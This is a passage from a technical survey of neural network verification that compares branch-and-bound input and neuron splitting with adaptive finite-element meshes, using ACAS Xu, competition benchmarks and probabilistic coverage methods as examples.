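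Their proof translates a graph problem into a network. Each node of a graph has one of k colours, and the problem is to decide whether the graph contains k nodes, one of each colour, all connected to each other. The network has one input per colour. They give every node its own number, chosen so that no two pairs of nodes have numbers with the same sum. The output gains up to 1 for each input that is close to the number of a node of its colour. It also gains up to 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum is close to the sum of two connected nodes' numbers.

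For k = 5, the largest output is 15 if the five nodes exist and at most 14 if they do not. Proving that the output stays below 14.5 therefore proves that no such nodes exist. The high outputs occur only in tiny regions around the right combinations of numbers, so these networks can contain the hidden dips that a verifier has to rule out. The two cases differ by at least 1, so the difficulty does not come from claims that are only barely true.

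A simple algorithm comes close to the best possible running time. It lists every region on which the network is linear and solves a linear program on each one. With h hidden layers of at most n neurons each, this takes about n^(hd) steps, times a polynomial in N. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) also gives a running time for shallow networks that is polynomial in the network's size but exponential in the number of inputs. Each layer can multiply the number of linear regions, so deep networks can be hard to verify even when they have few inputs. Froese and colleagues proved that verification is NP-hard even with a single input if depth is unlimited.

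The hard networks in such proofs have carefully chosen weights, but small random changes to those weights probably don't make exact verification easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) analyses a model in which an adversary chooses a network and random noise then slightly changes every weight and bias. If some verifier had a polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary could choose, randomised algorithms could solve all problems in NP efficiently, which most researchers consider very unlikely.

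The proof turns a logical formula with M clauses into a network with one hidden layer. The network's maximum is at least M/60 above a threshold if the formula has a solution, and at least M/60 below it if every assignment violates at least a tenth of the clauses. The total effect of the noise also grows in proportion to M, but it changes the answer with probability at most e^(−M/8). Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually this hard.

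Results on ACAS Xu show that a trained network can be far from the worst case. The network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so the formula n^(hd) gives 50³⁰, or about 10⁵¹. In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, α,β-CROWN used an average of about 52,000 boxes for each property it proved, even without trimming. That is slightly fewer than the 59,049 boxes in a uniform grid with nine divisions along each input.

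## Kinks, hidden dips and cuts that follow the network

Adaptive meshes save the most work where a solution is not smooth, such as near the tip of a crack. Adversarial inputs also seem to reflect a lack of smoothness, because a tiny change to the input changes the network's answer. A network can be "not smooth" in several senses, which affect a verifier differently.

### What jumps and what does not

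The margin of a ReLU network is continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at kinks, where neurons switch on or off. The margin also has a kink wherever a different rival class becomes the highest-scoring one. A verifier avoids this second kind of kink by bounding the score difference against each rival separately.

The predicted class jumps at the boundary where the margin is zero. A mesh program would need many small cells along the boundary to approximate this jump. A verifier bounds the margin instead, so the jump itself causes no difficulty. The claim is false if the boundary crosses the region. If the boundary lies just outside, the margin is small near that side, and the verifier needs small boxes there.

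The worst input can jump too. Let the margin be m(x) = 1 − |x|, with x between −0.5 and 0.49. The smallest margin is 0.5, at x = −0.5. If the right end moves to 0.51, the smallest margin becomes 0.49, at x = 0.51. The worst input moves by 1.01, but the smallest margin changes by only 0.01. In general, if no side of a box moves by more than δ, the smallest margin changes by at most K·δ, where K is a Lipschitz constant of the margin.

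This jump cannot make a proof wrong, but it can make the scores that guide the proof less reliable. The slack at the input where the linear bound is lowest may change completely after a small cut, and an attack that starts from the worst input of the previous box may start in the wrong place.

### Dips that samples miss

A dip in the margin can also be too narrow for a search to find. Suppose the margin is 0.5 throughout the five-dimensional unit cube, except in a small cube of half-width 0.05, where it falls steadily to −0.5 at the centre. The dip fills 0.1⁵ of the cube, or 1/100,000. The probability that 100,000 random samples all miss it is

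(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%.

Most points in the dip are not counterexamples, because the margin is negative only within 0.025 of the centre. That smaller cube fills about 1/3,200,000 of the region, so there is a 97% chance that 100,000 samples all miss it. Gradient descent does better, because it reaches a counterexample from any start in the dip. But it makes no progress from starts outside the dip, where the margin is flat. With ten inputs instead of five, there is a 99.999% chance that 100,000 starts would all miss a dip of the same width.

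A regular grid of 100,000 points, ten along each input, would hit every dip of this width. But the grid is reliable only if no dip is narrower, and showing that requires a limit on the network's slope.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that takes this risk. SobolBox evaluates a network at evenly spread points and improves the most promising ones by optimisation. If the range of outputs it finds contains no violation, it reports the claim as true. Its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

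A narrow dip resembles data oscillation, the fine detail in a load that a coarse mesh averages away. A verifier's bound cannot overlook a dip, because it comes from the network's weights, which include those of the neurons that create the dip. For example, let

m(x) = 0.5 − 8·ReLU(x − 0.25) + 16·ReLU(x − 0.3) − 8·ReLU(x − 0.35), with x between 0 and 1.

This margin is 0.5 everywhere except between 0.25 and 0.35, where it dips to 0.1. The table shows the bounds from linear relaxation with the best slopes, as the verifier halves each interval that fails.

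| Interval | Certified lower bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | −2.86 | Split |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0 to 0.5 | −1.42 | Split |
| 0 to 0.25 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | −0.14 | Split |
| 0.375 to 0.5 | 0.5 | Safe |
| 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.02 | Safe |

The verifier narrows its search to the dip in three cuts, without needing a sample to land there. A proof therefore remains correct even if a hidden dip makes it longer.

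### Linear bounds at a kink

Each cut in this example leaves one half with no kink. Every neuron in that half is always on or always off, so the network is linear there and the bound is exact. In a deep network, the verifier also needs tight enough pre-activation bounds to prove that no neuron switches.

If a kink crosses the box, halving the box only halves the gap between the ReLU and its upper line, so the bound error typically has convergence order 1. The error can be smaller if the margin is lowest at a point where the lines touch the ReLUs.

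Only a small fraction of the boxes in a fine grid touch any one kink. Dividing each of five inputs into 32 intervals gives about 33.6 million boxes, and the kink x₁ = x₂ passes through the interior of about 1 million of them. Halving every side multiplies the total by 32 and the number of boxes on the kink by 16. But the verifier needs small boxes along the kink only where the margin is small.

Mesh programs have the same problem when a solution has a kink. Suppose a string carries a load concentrated at x = 1/3. Its shape is two straight pieces that meet there. Repeated halving never places a cell boundary at exactly 1/3, so one cell always contains the kink. Each halving of that cell reduces the energy error only by a factor of √2, so a thousandfold reduction takes about 20 halvings. A mesh with a boundary at 1/3 gives the exact solution with two cells.

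In one dimension, each extra halving adds only one cell. In two or three dimensions, the kink is a line or a surface, for example where heat flows from one material into another, and small cells have to cover all of it. Engineers therefore often align the faces of the cells with such an interface. Refinement towards a single point, such as the tip of a crack, needs far fewer cells.

A verifier can calculate where the first layer's kinks lie, because each kink is the flat surface where one neuron's pre-activation is zero. But most of these surfaces are slanted, so cuts along the input axes cannot follow them.

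Neurons can also have kinks where the margin has none. In the constant-margin example, the neurons' kinks cancelled and the margin was smooth, but linear relaxation still needed many boxes. The competition's Relusplitter benchmark uses this effect by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more neurons that can switch, which makes the same claim harder to prove. The error of a finite element method depends on the smoothness of the solution, while a verifier's error also depends on how the network computes its outputs.

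### Cutting along every kink

*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studies cuts that follow the kinks of a network with one hidden layer. It bounds the network with a linear program that lets each neuron's output lie anywhere in the triangle between the ReLU and its upper line.

They prove that this bound becomes exact after cutting the region along every neuron's kink. Within each part, every neuron is then either always on or always off, so every triangle shrinks to a line. But n neurons give up to 2ⁿ parts, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 neurons. Many of these parts are empty when there are few inputs. With five inputs, for example, 50 flat surfaces can divide the space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, though that is still a lot of linear programs for a single layer.

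A practical method has to choose a few of the cuts. Anderson, Ma and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of a given size from the first layer is NP-hard. They construct deeper networks in which each uncut neuron loosens the bounds on a particular set of later neurons. The best choice leaves the fewest later neurons with looser bounds in total, and finding it is equivalent to a known NP-hard problem.

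The paper's introduction describes this result as if it applied to choosing a single neuron, but the best single cut is not hard to find. A program can try each neuron and solve one linear program for each of the two parts, which takes 100 linear programs for a layer of 50 neurons. This is a trial split that cuts at kinks instead of along input axes.

To avoid so many trials, they derive a formula for an upper bound on the relaxation's error, assuming that every neuron contributes its largest possible error at once, and look for the cut that makes this bound smallest. But if the pre-activation limits are exact, as they assume, the bound is the same for every cut. A neuron that can switch contributes |Aᵢ|uᵢ, where Aᵢ is its coefficient in the margin, and cutting along its kink leaves uᵢ unchanged in the part where the neuron is on. The formula also caps the contribution using the region's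 diameter, but the cap is never smaller than uᵢ when the limits are exact.

The choice therefore comes from a simplification, which they justify by arguing that the diameter is usually small. It gives a neuron with a negative coefficient the score

|Aᵢ| · uᵢ|lᵢ| / (uᵢ + |lᵢ|)

and a neuron with a positive coefficient a score of zero. The program cuts along the kink of the neuron with the highest score. Although the derivation does not fully justify this rule, the score has a clear meaning. It is the largest slack that the neuron's upper line can have anywhere in the region.

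The rule works on the variant of the two-input network with a constant of 3.1, where measuring slack only at the selected minimum point gave both neurons a score of zero. With the rule, neuron 2 scores 0.375 and neuron 1 still scores zero, so the program cuts along x₁ = 0.5. The bounds on the two parts are 0.1 and 1.1, which completes the proof.

An a posteriori estimator uses the computed solution to estimate the error. The score and the limit on the error are not estimators of this kind, because the program can calculate both before it solves the relaxation. The worst-case limit is reliable but not efficient. In the original two-input network, with a constant of 3.25, the two neurons that switch contribute 2 to the limit, while the error with the best slopes is 0.125. On a region with no kinks, the error is zero, but neurons that are always on still add to the limit.

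### How well the chosen cuts work

Anderson, Ma and colleagues compared their rule with FSB, the rule that looks one split ahead, on networks with one hidden layer. The networks classified breast cancer data with 30 measurements per patient, MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. For every perturbation size and number of cuts, their rule proved at least as many inputs robust as FSB did. The largest gains were about 10 percentage points on the cancer data and 20 on each image set.

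These tests used only 15 inputs per network, so a gain of 20 percentage points is three inputs. After each cut, the pseudocode for the search continues only with the part that has the worse bound and never returns to the other part, even if that part has failed too. If the program followed the pseudocode exactly, some of its proofs may be incomplete.

They also measured how much a single cut improved the bound on random networks with five inputs and ten neurons in each hidden layer. The table includes semidefinite programming, a relaxation that takes more computation but retains some of the relations between neurons. For this, they halved the region along an input axis.

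| Hidden layers | Improvement, linear programming | Improvement, semidefinite programming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.79% | 1.12% |
| 2 | 3.03% | 19.94% |
| 3 | 0.00% | 5.31% |
| 4 | 0.00% | 6.93% |
| 5 | 0.00% | 10.68% |
| 6 | 0.00% | 6.00% |

With linear programming, one cut makes almost no difference in networks with three or more layers. It fixes only one neuron, and the errors of all the others still build up from layer to layer. The table shows one random network per depth, so the exact percentages mean little, but the drop for linear programming is very steep.

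For deeper networks, the rule needs a coefficient for each neuron in the earlier layers. Anderson, Ma and colleagues approximate these coefficients by treating each layer as if it were the output and comparing its two largest values. They built this version into α,β-CROWN and tested it against a variant of FSB on two CIFAR-10 benchmarks. On one benchmark, the verifier proved 30 of 56 inputs robust with either rule. On the other, it proved 60 of 72 with the new rule and 61 with the FSB variant. Running times were also similar, so the new rule's advantage on shallow networks did not carry over to deeper ones.

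### Slanted cuts through a box

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) gives a simple example of what slanted cuts can do. A network computes the larger of two inputs as x + ReLU(y − x), with x and y between 0 and 1, and the verifier must prove that the output never exceeds 1. Linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5.

Halving the inputs never completes this proof. Consider a box that has one corner at (1, 1) and sides of length p and q. The relaxation's upper bound on it is

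1 + pq/(p + q),

which exceeds 1 however small the box is. A single cut along the diagonal y = x is enough, because the output is simply y on one side and x on the other.

The example also depends on the output reaching the claimed limit of 1. If the limit were 1.01, a square box at the corner would pass once its sides were shorter than 0.02, and repeated halving would finish. The slanted cut would then reduce the number of boxes but would not be essential.

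A slanted cut leaves pieces that are no longer boxes, so the simple formula for the minimum of a linear function over a box doesn't apply. Hjort and Rezine's program, DCut, rotates the coordinates until the cut is parallel to a side, then uses linear programming to find the smallest box around the piece in these coordinates. This box may extend beyond the piece, and in the example it again gives a bound of 1.5. DCut then returns to the original coordinates but keeps the information that the neuron is on. The output is now exactly y, and the bound is 1.

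Beyond the first layer, a neuron's kink may bend wherever it meets the kink of an earlier neuron. DCut has only a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the pre-activation, so it may have to split a region into three pieces. The neuron is on where the lower bound is positive, off where the upper bound is negative, and undecided in between. Hjort and Rezine do not guarantee that the program will finish.

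DCut analysed fewer subproblems than ReluVal in 93.53% of cases on the ACAS Xu networks. The table shows two of the cases with large differences.

| Case | Subproblems proved safe, DCut | Subproblems proved safe, ReluVal |
|---|---|---|
| One network, property 1 | 17,532 | 621,592 |
| One network, property 3 | 64 | 33,000 |

However, DCut was faster in only 11.58% of cases, because it has to solve linear programs for every cut. The slanted cuts may not account for the whole reduction in subproblems, because DCut also uses a tighter relaxation than ReluVal and keeps the neurons' bounds from earlier steps.

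In *Efficient Complete Verification of Neural Networks via Layer-wised Splitting and Refinement*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2022) always cut along the kink of a neuron from the first layer that still has undecided neurons. All earlier layers are linear within the piece being cut, so the kink is flat there and the cut fixes the neuron on both sides. On an ACAS Xu network, no piece can therefore need more than 300 such cuts. Halving an input range gives no such limit, because it may not fix any neuron.

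Their program, LayerSAR, also uses the cuts to trim the box. In one example, both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the linear bound shows that any counterexample must satisfy 2y − 3x > 1. The program cuts along 3x − 2y = 0, the kink of the first neuron. No counterexample can lie where 3x − 2y is positive, so that piece is safe. In the other piece, the inequality limits x to at most about 1/3 and y to at least 1/2, which leaves a box with a sixth of the original area. One more bound completes the proof.

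On ACAS Xu, LayerSAR was on average at least 114 times faster than Neurify and 2.1 times faster than nnenum, another complete verifier. These comparisons are between whole programs, so they do not show how much of the speedup came from the choice of cuts.

### Splitting neurons instead of boxes

Verifiers that split neurons also divide the region along the kinks, so they are in effect building a mesh fitted to the network. They usually don't compute the shapes of the pieces, but describe each piece by a list of neurons that they assume to be on or off.

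The verifier can use these assumptions while still computing bounds over the original box. If a neuron is on, its pre-activation z is at least zero, so subtracting βz from the margin m for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise it. A lower bound on m − βz over the whole box is therefore also a lower bound on m over the piece. For example, suppose m = 0.5 + x − y on the unit square, and the piece is where z = x − y is at least zero. The minimum of m over the square is −0.5, at (0, 1), which is outside the piece. With β = 1, m − βz is 0.5 everywhere, which proves the piece safe. α,β-CROWN builds such terms into its backward pass and adjusts β by gradient ascent.

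A search over N neurons never has to go deeper than N splits, because the network is linear once every neuron's state is fixed. Cuts along the input axes have no such limit, because a slanted kink that crosses a box also crosses at least one of the smaller boxes made by cutting it.

Neuron splitting has another advantage for images. Suppose a first-layer neuron gives equal weight to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, and every pixel may change by the same amount. Halving one pixel's range narrows the neuron's pre-activation range by only about 0.06%. Halving the ranges of 100 pixels narrows it by only about 6%, but can produce 2¹⁰⁰ boxes. If the neuron had only five inputs, a single cut would narrow its range by 10%. Splitting the neuron removes its relaxation error completely, however many inputs there are.

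A verifier can split a neuron even if its activation function is smooth and has no kink, like the sigmoid. It divides the neuron's pre-activation range and fits closer lines on each part. Akinwande and colleagues describe a rule that quickly estimates the improvement from such a split by passing linear bounds from the neuron straight back to the inputs.

Neuron splitting is still not enough for many image classifiers. Ladner and colleagues report tests on six networks trained to be robust and easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 claims and ran out of time on 2,994. On one network, it timed out on 14.33% of the claims.

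### What competing verifiers split

Thirteen tools took part in the 2026 competition, and several chose whether to split inputs or neurons according to the problem. α,β-CROWN, which can split either, came first, as it had in 2025. Vibecheck, which came second, combines several kinds of bound with a branch-and-bound search on a graphics processor. PyRAT, in third place, splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA came sixth and splits both at the same time.

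Agate splits only inputs and came last, but its result is weak evidence against input splitting. It used interval arithmetic, which gives loose bounds, and a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

Input splitting remains practical for a substantial part of the competition. Six of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track, including ACAS Xu and several control problems, have at most six inputs. By contrast, the CIFAR-100 networks have 3,072 inputs and the VGGNet-16 network has about 150,000.

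The number of inputs also depends on how the problem is formulated. In the cGAN benchmark, one part of the network generates a picture of a vehicle ahead and another estimates how far away it is. The network has only five inputs (the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings), so the verifier can split boxes even though the network processes images and has up to 68 million parameters.

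The MetaRoom benchmark involves a camera that moves along or rotates around one axis, so a single number describes each change. But the benchmark gives the verifier separate upper and lower limits for each of 5,376 pixel values. This box has far too many dimensions to split, and it contains many images that no camera movement could produce.

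## Measuring what fraction of the inputs is safe

A yes-or-no proof fails if one tiny box remains undecided. Sometimes it is enough to know what fraction of a region is safe, or how likely a random input is to be safe. A verifier can then leave some boxes undecided and still give a useful answer, much as a mesh program stops with a small remaining error.

### Why the uncertainty adds up

Suppose a verifier has sorted the boxes of a region into safe, unsafe and undecided ones. A box is unsafe if a certified upper bound on its margins is zero or negative. Let s be the fraction of the region's volume in safe boxes, called the coverage, and let r be the fraction in undecided boxes. The true safe fraction p then satisfies

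s ≤ p ≤ s + r.

Each undecided box adds its volume to r. If the inputs follow a probability distribution, the same formula holds with probabilities instead of volumes.

In mesh theory's terms, r is a reliable estimator of the error p − s with a constant of 1, so the error is never larger than r. It can overestimate: if only a tenth of the undecided volume is safe, r is ten times the error. But it is local in a stronger sense than a finite element indicator, because the volume of a box limits the error from that box regardless of what happens in other boxes. A tolerance on r also means the same thing for every network, unlike a tolerance on the margin, whose meaning depends on the scale of the network's scores.

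The choice of which box to split now matters. Suppose four undecided boxes contain 4%, 3%, 2% and 1% of the region, and the tolerance is 5%. Settling the two largest reduces r from 10% to 3%, so the verifier can stop. Dörfler marking with θ = 0.5, applied to the volumes themselves, would select the same two boxes. However, a box's volume is only the most that splitting it could take off r. A large box may stay undecided after many cuts, while a smaller one passes after a single cut.

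### An adaptive mesh for ACAS Xu

*Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Network Using Adaptive Mesh*, a 2026 software example from MathWorks, the maker of MATLAB, examines one of the 45 networks. It fixes the distance to the intruder at 15,000 feet and the speeds of the two aircraft at 954.6 and 1,050 feet per second. The other two inputs, the angle to the intruder and the intruder's heading, each range over a full circle.

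The program starts with one box that covers this two-dimensional slice. It evaluates the network at the centre of each box and tries to prove that the advisory is the same throughout the box. If the proof fails, it splits the box and tries again on the parts, unless the box is narrower than 0.01 radians. An advisory proven stable could still be wrong, because the program compares the network only with itself.

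The program processed 45,565 boxes and proved 99.0% of the slice stable. The resulting map shows a small region where the network's advisory is a strong right turn, surrounded by regions where it is a weak right turn or no turn. MathWorks suggests that the network may not be trustworthy there and that the region needs further analysis or retraining.

As motivation, the example mentions that a uniform grid with eight intervals per input left 82% of its boxes unproven. That result is not comparable with those from the adaptive mesh, because the grid covers the whole five-dimensional input domain. The companion example, MathWorks' *Verify Global Stability of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, describes the grid and increases it to 12 intervals per input. The program then checks 248,832 boxes in 16.1 seconds and proves 35.5% of the domain stable. The advisory was "clear of conflict" in every box that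 passed, so the grid did not prove stability in any region where the network advises a turn.

A fairer comparison would use a uniform grid on the same slice. Halving each angle ten times produces boxes about 0.006 radians wide, the smallest the adaptive program would reach. A uniform grid of these boxes would contain 1,048,576, which is 23 times as many as the adaptive program processed. The speedup could be less than 23-fold, because a computer can check all the boxes of a uniform grid in parallel, while the adaptive program must finish each round before starting the next.

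The test on each box returns only a category, such as "verified" or "unproven", and doesn't measure how close a proof came to succeeding, so this adaptive mesh has no error estimator. The program splits every unproven box that is still large enough, without ranking the boxes by volume. Ranking would not have reduced the number of boxes in this run, because the program continued until it had split every unproven box down to the minimum size. The example also describes stopping once a chosen proportion of the domain is proved, although the loop in its code does not do this. With that rule, taking the largest boxes first could save work.

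### The part that never vanishes

If a decision boundary crosses a box, the network gives different advisories within it, so even perfect bounds cannot prove that the advisory is constant there. The test returns "unproven" for such a box, as MathWorks explains in its guide to local robustness. The 1% of the slice that remained unproven contains the decision boundaries.

The same happens when a verifier sorts inputs into safe and unsafe ones, as VERAPAK does. Smaller boxes reduce the remainder without removing it. In d dimensions, the boundary is a surface of dimension d − 1. If A is its area and h is the width of the smallest boxes, then

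- the number of boxes on the boundary is roughly proportional to A/h^(d−1), and
- each has volume h^d, so their total volume is roughly proportional to A·h.

Halving h therefore halves the undecided volume and multiplies the number of boundary boxes by 2^(d−1), which is 2 with two inputs and 16 with five.

The MathWorks run fits this rule. The unproven part of the slice amounts to about 10,400 of the smallest boxes. By the rule, about 5,200 failed one level earlier, 2,600 the level before that, and so on, for a total of about 10,400 splits. If each split produced four boxes, the program would have processed about 41,600 boxes, not far below the actual 45,565. So the boundaries, rather than loose bounds, probably caused most of the work.

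Adaptive boxes improve the convergence rate much less when there are more inputs. As the number of boxes N grows, the undecided volume with two inputs falls like N^(−1/2) on a uniform grid and like 1/N with an adaptive method. With five inputs, the rates are N^(−1/5) and N^(−1/4). To reduce the undecided volume by a factor of ten with two inputs, a uniform grid therefore needs 100 times as many boxes, and an adaptive method needs 10 times as many. With five inputs, the factors are 100,000 and 10,000.

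The five-dimensional grid has not reached this rate. Going from 8 to 12 intervals per input should multiply the number of boundary boxes by 1.5⁴, or about 5, but the number of unproven boxes rose by a factor of 6. Many of the unproven boxes probably failed because their bounds were loose. Even if the unproven fraction fell in proportion to the box width beyond 12 intervals, reducing it from 64.5% to 1% would take about 774 intervals per input, and the remaining 1% would contain about 2.8 trillion boxes.

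### Keeping the safe part of a box

A verifier can do better by counting as safe the part of a box where the linear bound a·x + b is positive, as in Clip-and-Verify, rather than accepting or rejecting the whole box. If no neuron switches within the box and there is only one rival answer, this bound equals the margin, so the plane a·x + b = 0 is the exact boundary between safe and unsafe inputs and no part of the box remains undecided.

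*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to approximate the set of inputs for which a network gives a particular output. It describes the proved part of the set as a collection of polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides, and keeps splitting input regions until the collection is large enough. It can also compute an outer approximation, which contains every input in the set.

PREMAP refines the region with the largest gap between the true set and the proved part. It estimates this gap by sampling. Suppose a box has volume 0.1 and the program tests 1,000 random inputs in it. If 600 give the desired output and 450 of these lie in the proved polytope, the estimated gap is

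0.1 × (600 − 450)/1,000 = 0.015.

This estimate is closer to a finite element indicator than the box's volume is, because it approximates how much a perfect refinement would add. It isn't reliable, since the samples could all miss a small unproved part. A bad estimate affects only the order in which boxes are split, because the polytopes come from certified bounds. The coverage figures are less certain than the polytopes, because the program also estimates the volume of the true set by sampling.

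To choose a cut, PREMAP tries halving each input range and estimates the total volume of the two new polytopes. Early in a run these polytopes are often empty, which would give every cut a score of zero. The score therefore also gives partial credit to samples that come close to satisfying the bounds. PREMAP similarly tunes the slopes α to enlarge the polytope instead of raising the bound at the worst input, which matters for a robustness proof but may contribute almost nothing to the volume.

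The table compares PREMAP with a method that computes the set exactly. PREMAP's target was 90% of the true set. The parking task has two inputs, and the other task uses nine networks for vertical collision avoidance.

| Task | Exact method: polytopes | Time (s) | PREMAP: polytopes | Time (s) | Share of true set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle parking | 13 | 3,175 | 4 | 1.12 | 94.5% |
| Collision avoidance | 131 | 6,363 | 15 | 10.8 | 90.8% |

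Giving up the last few percent thus made solving the problem hundreds or thousands of times faster, although the two programs also use different methods. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did not separately test their rule for choosing regions, but they found that a new rule for choosing which inputs to cut reached the same precision as their earlier method in about half the time.

### Dividing the gap among inputs and neurons

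A volume tells a verifier which region to refine but not what to split there. Albool and Shoukry (2026), in *BernBRS*, combine a queue ordered by estimated volume with a score for each possible split. Their method applies to networks whose activation functions are polynomials in a particular form, called Bernstein polynomials. It encloses each activation function between two parallel lines, which leads to linear upper and lower bounds U(x) and L(x) on the output. The gap between them is exactly

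U(x) − L(x) = sum over all neurons of |Λⱼ|βⱼ,

where βⱼ is the vertical distance between neuron j's two lines and Λⱼ is the neuron's coefficient in the backward pass. This resembles the slack identity, except that the gap is the same at every input, so the verifier doesn't have to choose a point at which to measure it.

Halving a neuron's pre-activation interval reduces βⱼ by a factor of about four, which removes about three quarters of that neuron's share of the gap. Halving an input range narrows the intervals of many neurons at once, but each by less. If all inputs contribute equally to every interval, halving one input range reduces the gap by about 19% with five inputs, but by only 0.13% with 784. If 100 neurons have equal shares of the gap, splitting one of them removes 0.75%. Ranking splits by the score therefore selects an input when there are five inputs and a neuron when there are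 784, without a separate rule about dimension.

When BernBRS chooses to split neurons, it can split several at once. It ranks them by score and selects the smallest group that accounts for at least 80% of the total. This is Dörfler marking, though not under that name, except that it selects neurons instead of cells and adds the scores without squaring them. From this group, BernBRS keeps only the neurons whose pre-activations are concentrated in a narrow part of their interval, and restricts them to that part one after another. Splitting p neurons this way gives at most 2p + 1 pieces, while dividing each interval into three independently would give 3^p.

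Albool and Shoukry tested BernBRS on image classifiers with up to 2.3 million parameters. The true set filled about half of each input box. Depending on the network, BernBRS proved between 2% and 85% of the true set on average, with about 400 splits per run. A baseline that split inputs proved none of it in any of 108 runs, despite a median of 4,095 splits. The scaling rule explains why input splitting failed, since these images have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the 80% rule from that of the different bounds.

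### Choosing boxes by probability

If some inputs are much more likely than others, a large box may hardly affect the answer. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* assumes normally distributed inputs and always refines the undecided box with the highest probability. If the inputs are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, which is easy to compute exactly.

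The program also tries to cut near the safety boundary. It tests random inputs in the box, discards most of those whose outputs are far from the boundary, and uses the rest to build a regression tree. The tree repeatedly splits the box, along one input at a time, so that the samples within each piece have similar outputs. The score also penalizes very thin pieces. The verifier then bounds the network's outputs over each piece and classifies the piece as safe, unsafe or undecided.

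In theory, the loop stops when the total undecided probability falls below a tolerance. In the experiments, it stops under an easier condition, when no single undecided box has a probability above the tolerance. With a limit of 10⁻⁵ per box, the total undecided probability on nine ACAS Xu networks was still between 1.5% and 7.6%. At 7.6%, at least 7,600 boxes remained undecided. ProbStar, a method that follows sets of inputs through the network, left between 4.6% and 12.0% undecided and took longer on every network.

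A more direct test of the cuts used versions of these networks with smooth activation functions. The baseline halved the longest side, and both programs used the same stopping rule, with a limit of 1,800 seconds. The table shows results for four of the nine networks.

| Network | Longest edge: undecided | Time (s) | Boundary-aware cuts: undecided | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-6 | 6.03% | 1,800 | 1.80% | 264 |
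| 3-1 | 1.55% | 1,413 | 1.35% | 68 |
| 3-6 | 22.62% | 1,800 | 6.82% | 1,189 |
| 4-1 | 1.63% | 1,020 | 1.36% | 60 |

Boundary-aware cuts were 17 to 21 times faster on the two networks where both programs finished. The settings came from a search over 250 combinations on the original network 1-6, so that network is not an independent test. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs, the method left 8% to 65% of the probability undecided.

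Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, check only whether the probability of a positive margin is at least some threshold, such as 0.95. Their program splits neurons instead of inputs. For each branch, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability that an input belongs to the branch and has a positive margin. It adds these up to bound the overall probability, and always splits the branch with the largest gap between its two bounds. The program can stop before the overall bounds are close together. For example, bounds of 0.96 and 0.99 are enough to show that the probability is above 0.95.

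The table compares how often BaB-prob and PV, a verifier that splits inputs, reached an answer within 120 seconds. One version of BaB-prob splits neurons in order from the first layer. The other combines BaBSR, the quick estimate of how much a split improves the bound, with a measure of how uncertain the neuron's state is.

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob, layer order | BaB-prob, BaBSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
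| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95.0% | 81.7% |
| Cersyve (control) | 2–5 | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |
| SafeNLP | 30 | 41.5% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 7.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% |

As with yes-or-no proofs, input splitting did well only when there were few inputs, and not always then. In practice, BaB-prob estimates the branch probabilities by sampling, so its answers are statistical. Wang and Tsiotras report a confidence above 99.99% in nearly all cases.

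### When the error in one cell affects others

The volumes and probabilities of separate boxes can be added, but when a network controls a moving vehicle, the boxes interact because the risk in one state depends on the states that can follow it. In *Generating probabilistic safety guarantees for neural network controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) calculate an upper bound on the probability that two aircraft come dangerously close (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The networks they test give climb and descent advisories and are separate from the ACAS Xu networks.

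The program first divides the network's four-dimensional input space into cells and uses ReluVal to find which advisories are possible in each. It splits any cell with more than one possible advisory until it reaches a minimum size. One version saves work by evaluating the network at each cell's corners first. If two corners give different advisories, the cell must be split anyway, so the program skips ReluVal and splits the cell only along the inputs where the advisory changes between neighbouring corners. This version took 656 seconds, compared with 2,500 when every split halved all the inputs and an estimated 16,000 for a uniform grid.

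The program then computes an upper bound on the collision probability for each cell. It assumes the worst advisory possible in the cell and, for each way the aircraft might move, the worst cell they could reach. Even with small cells near the decision boundaries, this bound was not useful. In a simplified problem with the intruder's vertical speed fixed, it was still 1.0, which any probability satisfies.

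Most of the error came from the transitions between cells. The program therefore compares the collision probabilities of the cells that could come next and splits the current cell if they differ by more than a threshold. The table shows the effect of this splitting for encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation.

| Threshold | Cells | Time (s) | Bound on collision probability |
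|---|---|---|---|
| No further splits | 340,000 | 157 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 690,000 | 218 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.3 million | 565 | 0.372 |
| 0.005 | 8.9 million | 1,546 | 0.0305 |
| 0.005, and also for differences between advisories | 12 million | 6,336 | 0.0268 |

A uniform grid at the smallest cell size would have 236 million cells. The range of probabilities is much like an error indicator, because it measures how much accuracy the program may lose by treating a whole cell as its worst point. Coarse cells elsewhere can also give a cell a poor bound, as in a finite element mesh. Here, those are the cells the aircraft may enter later.

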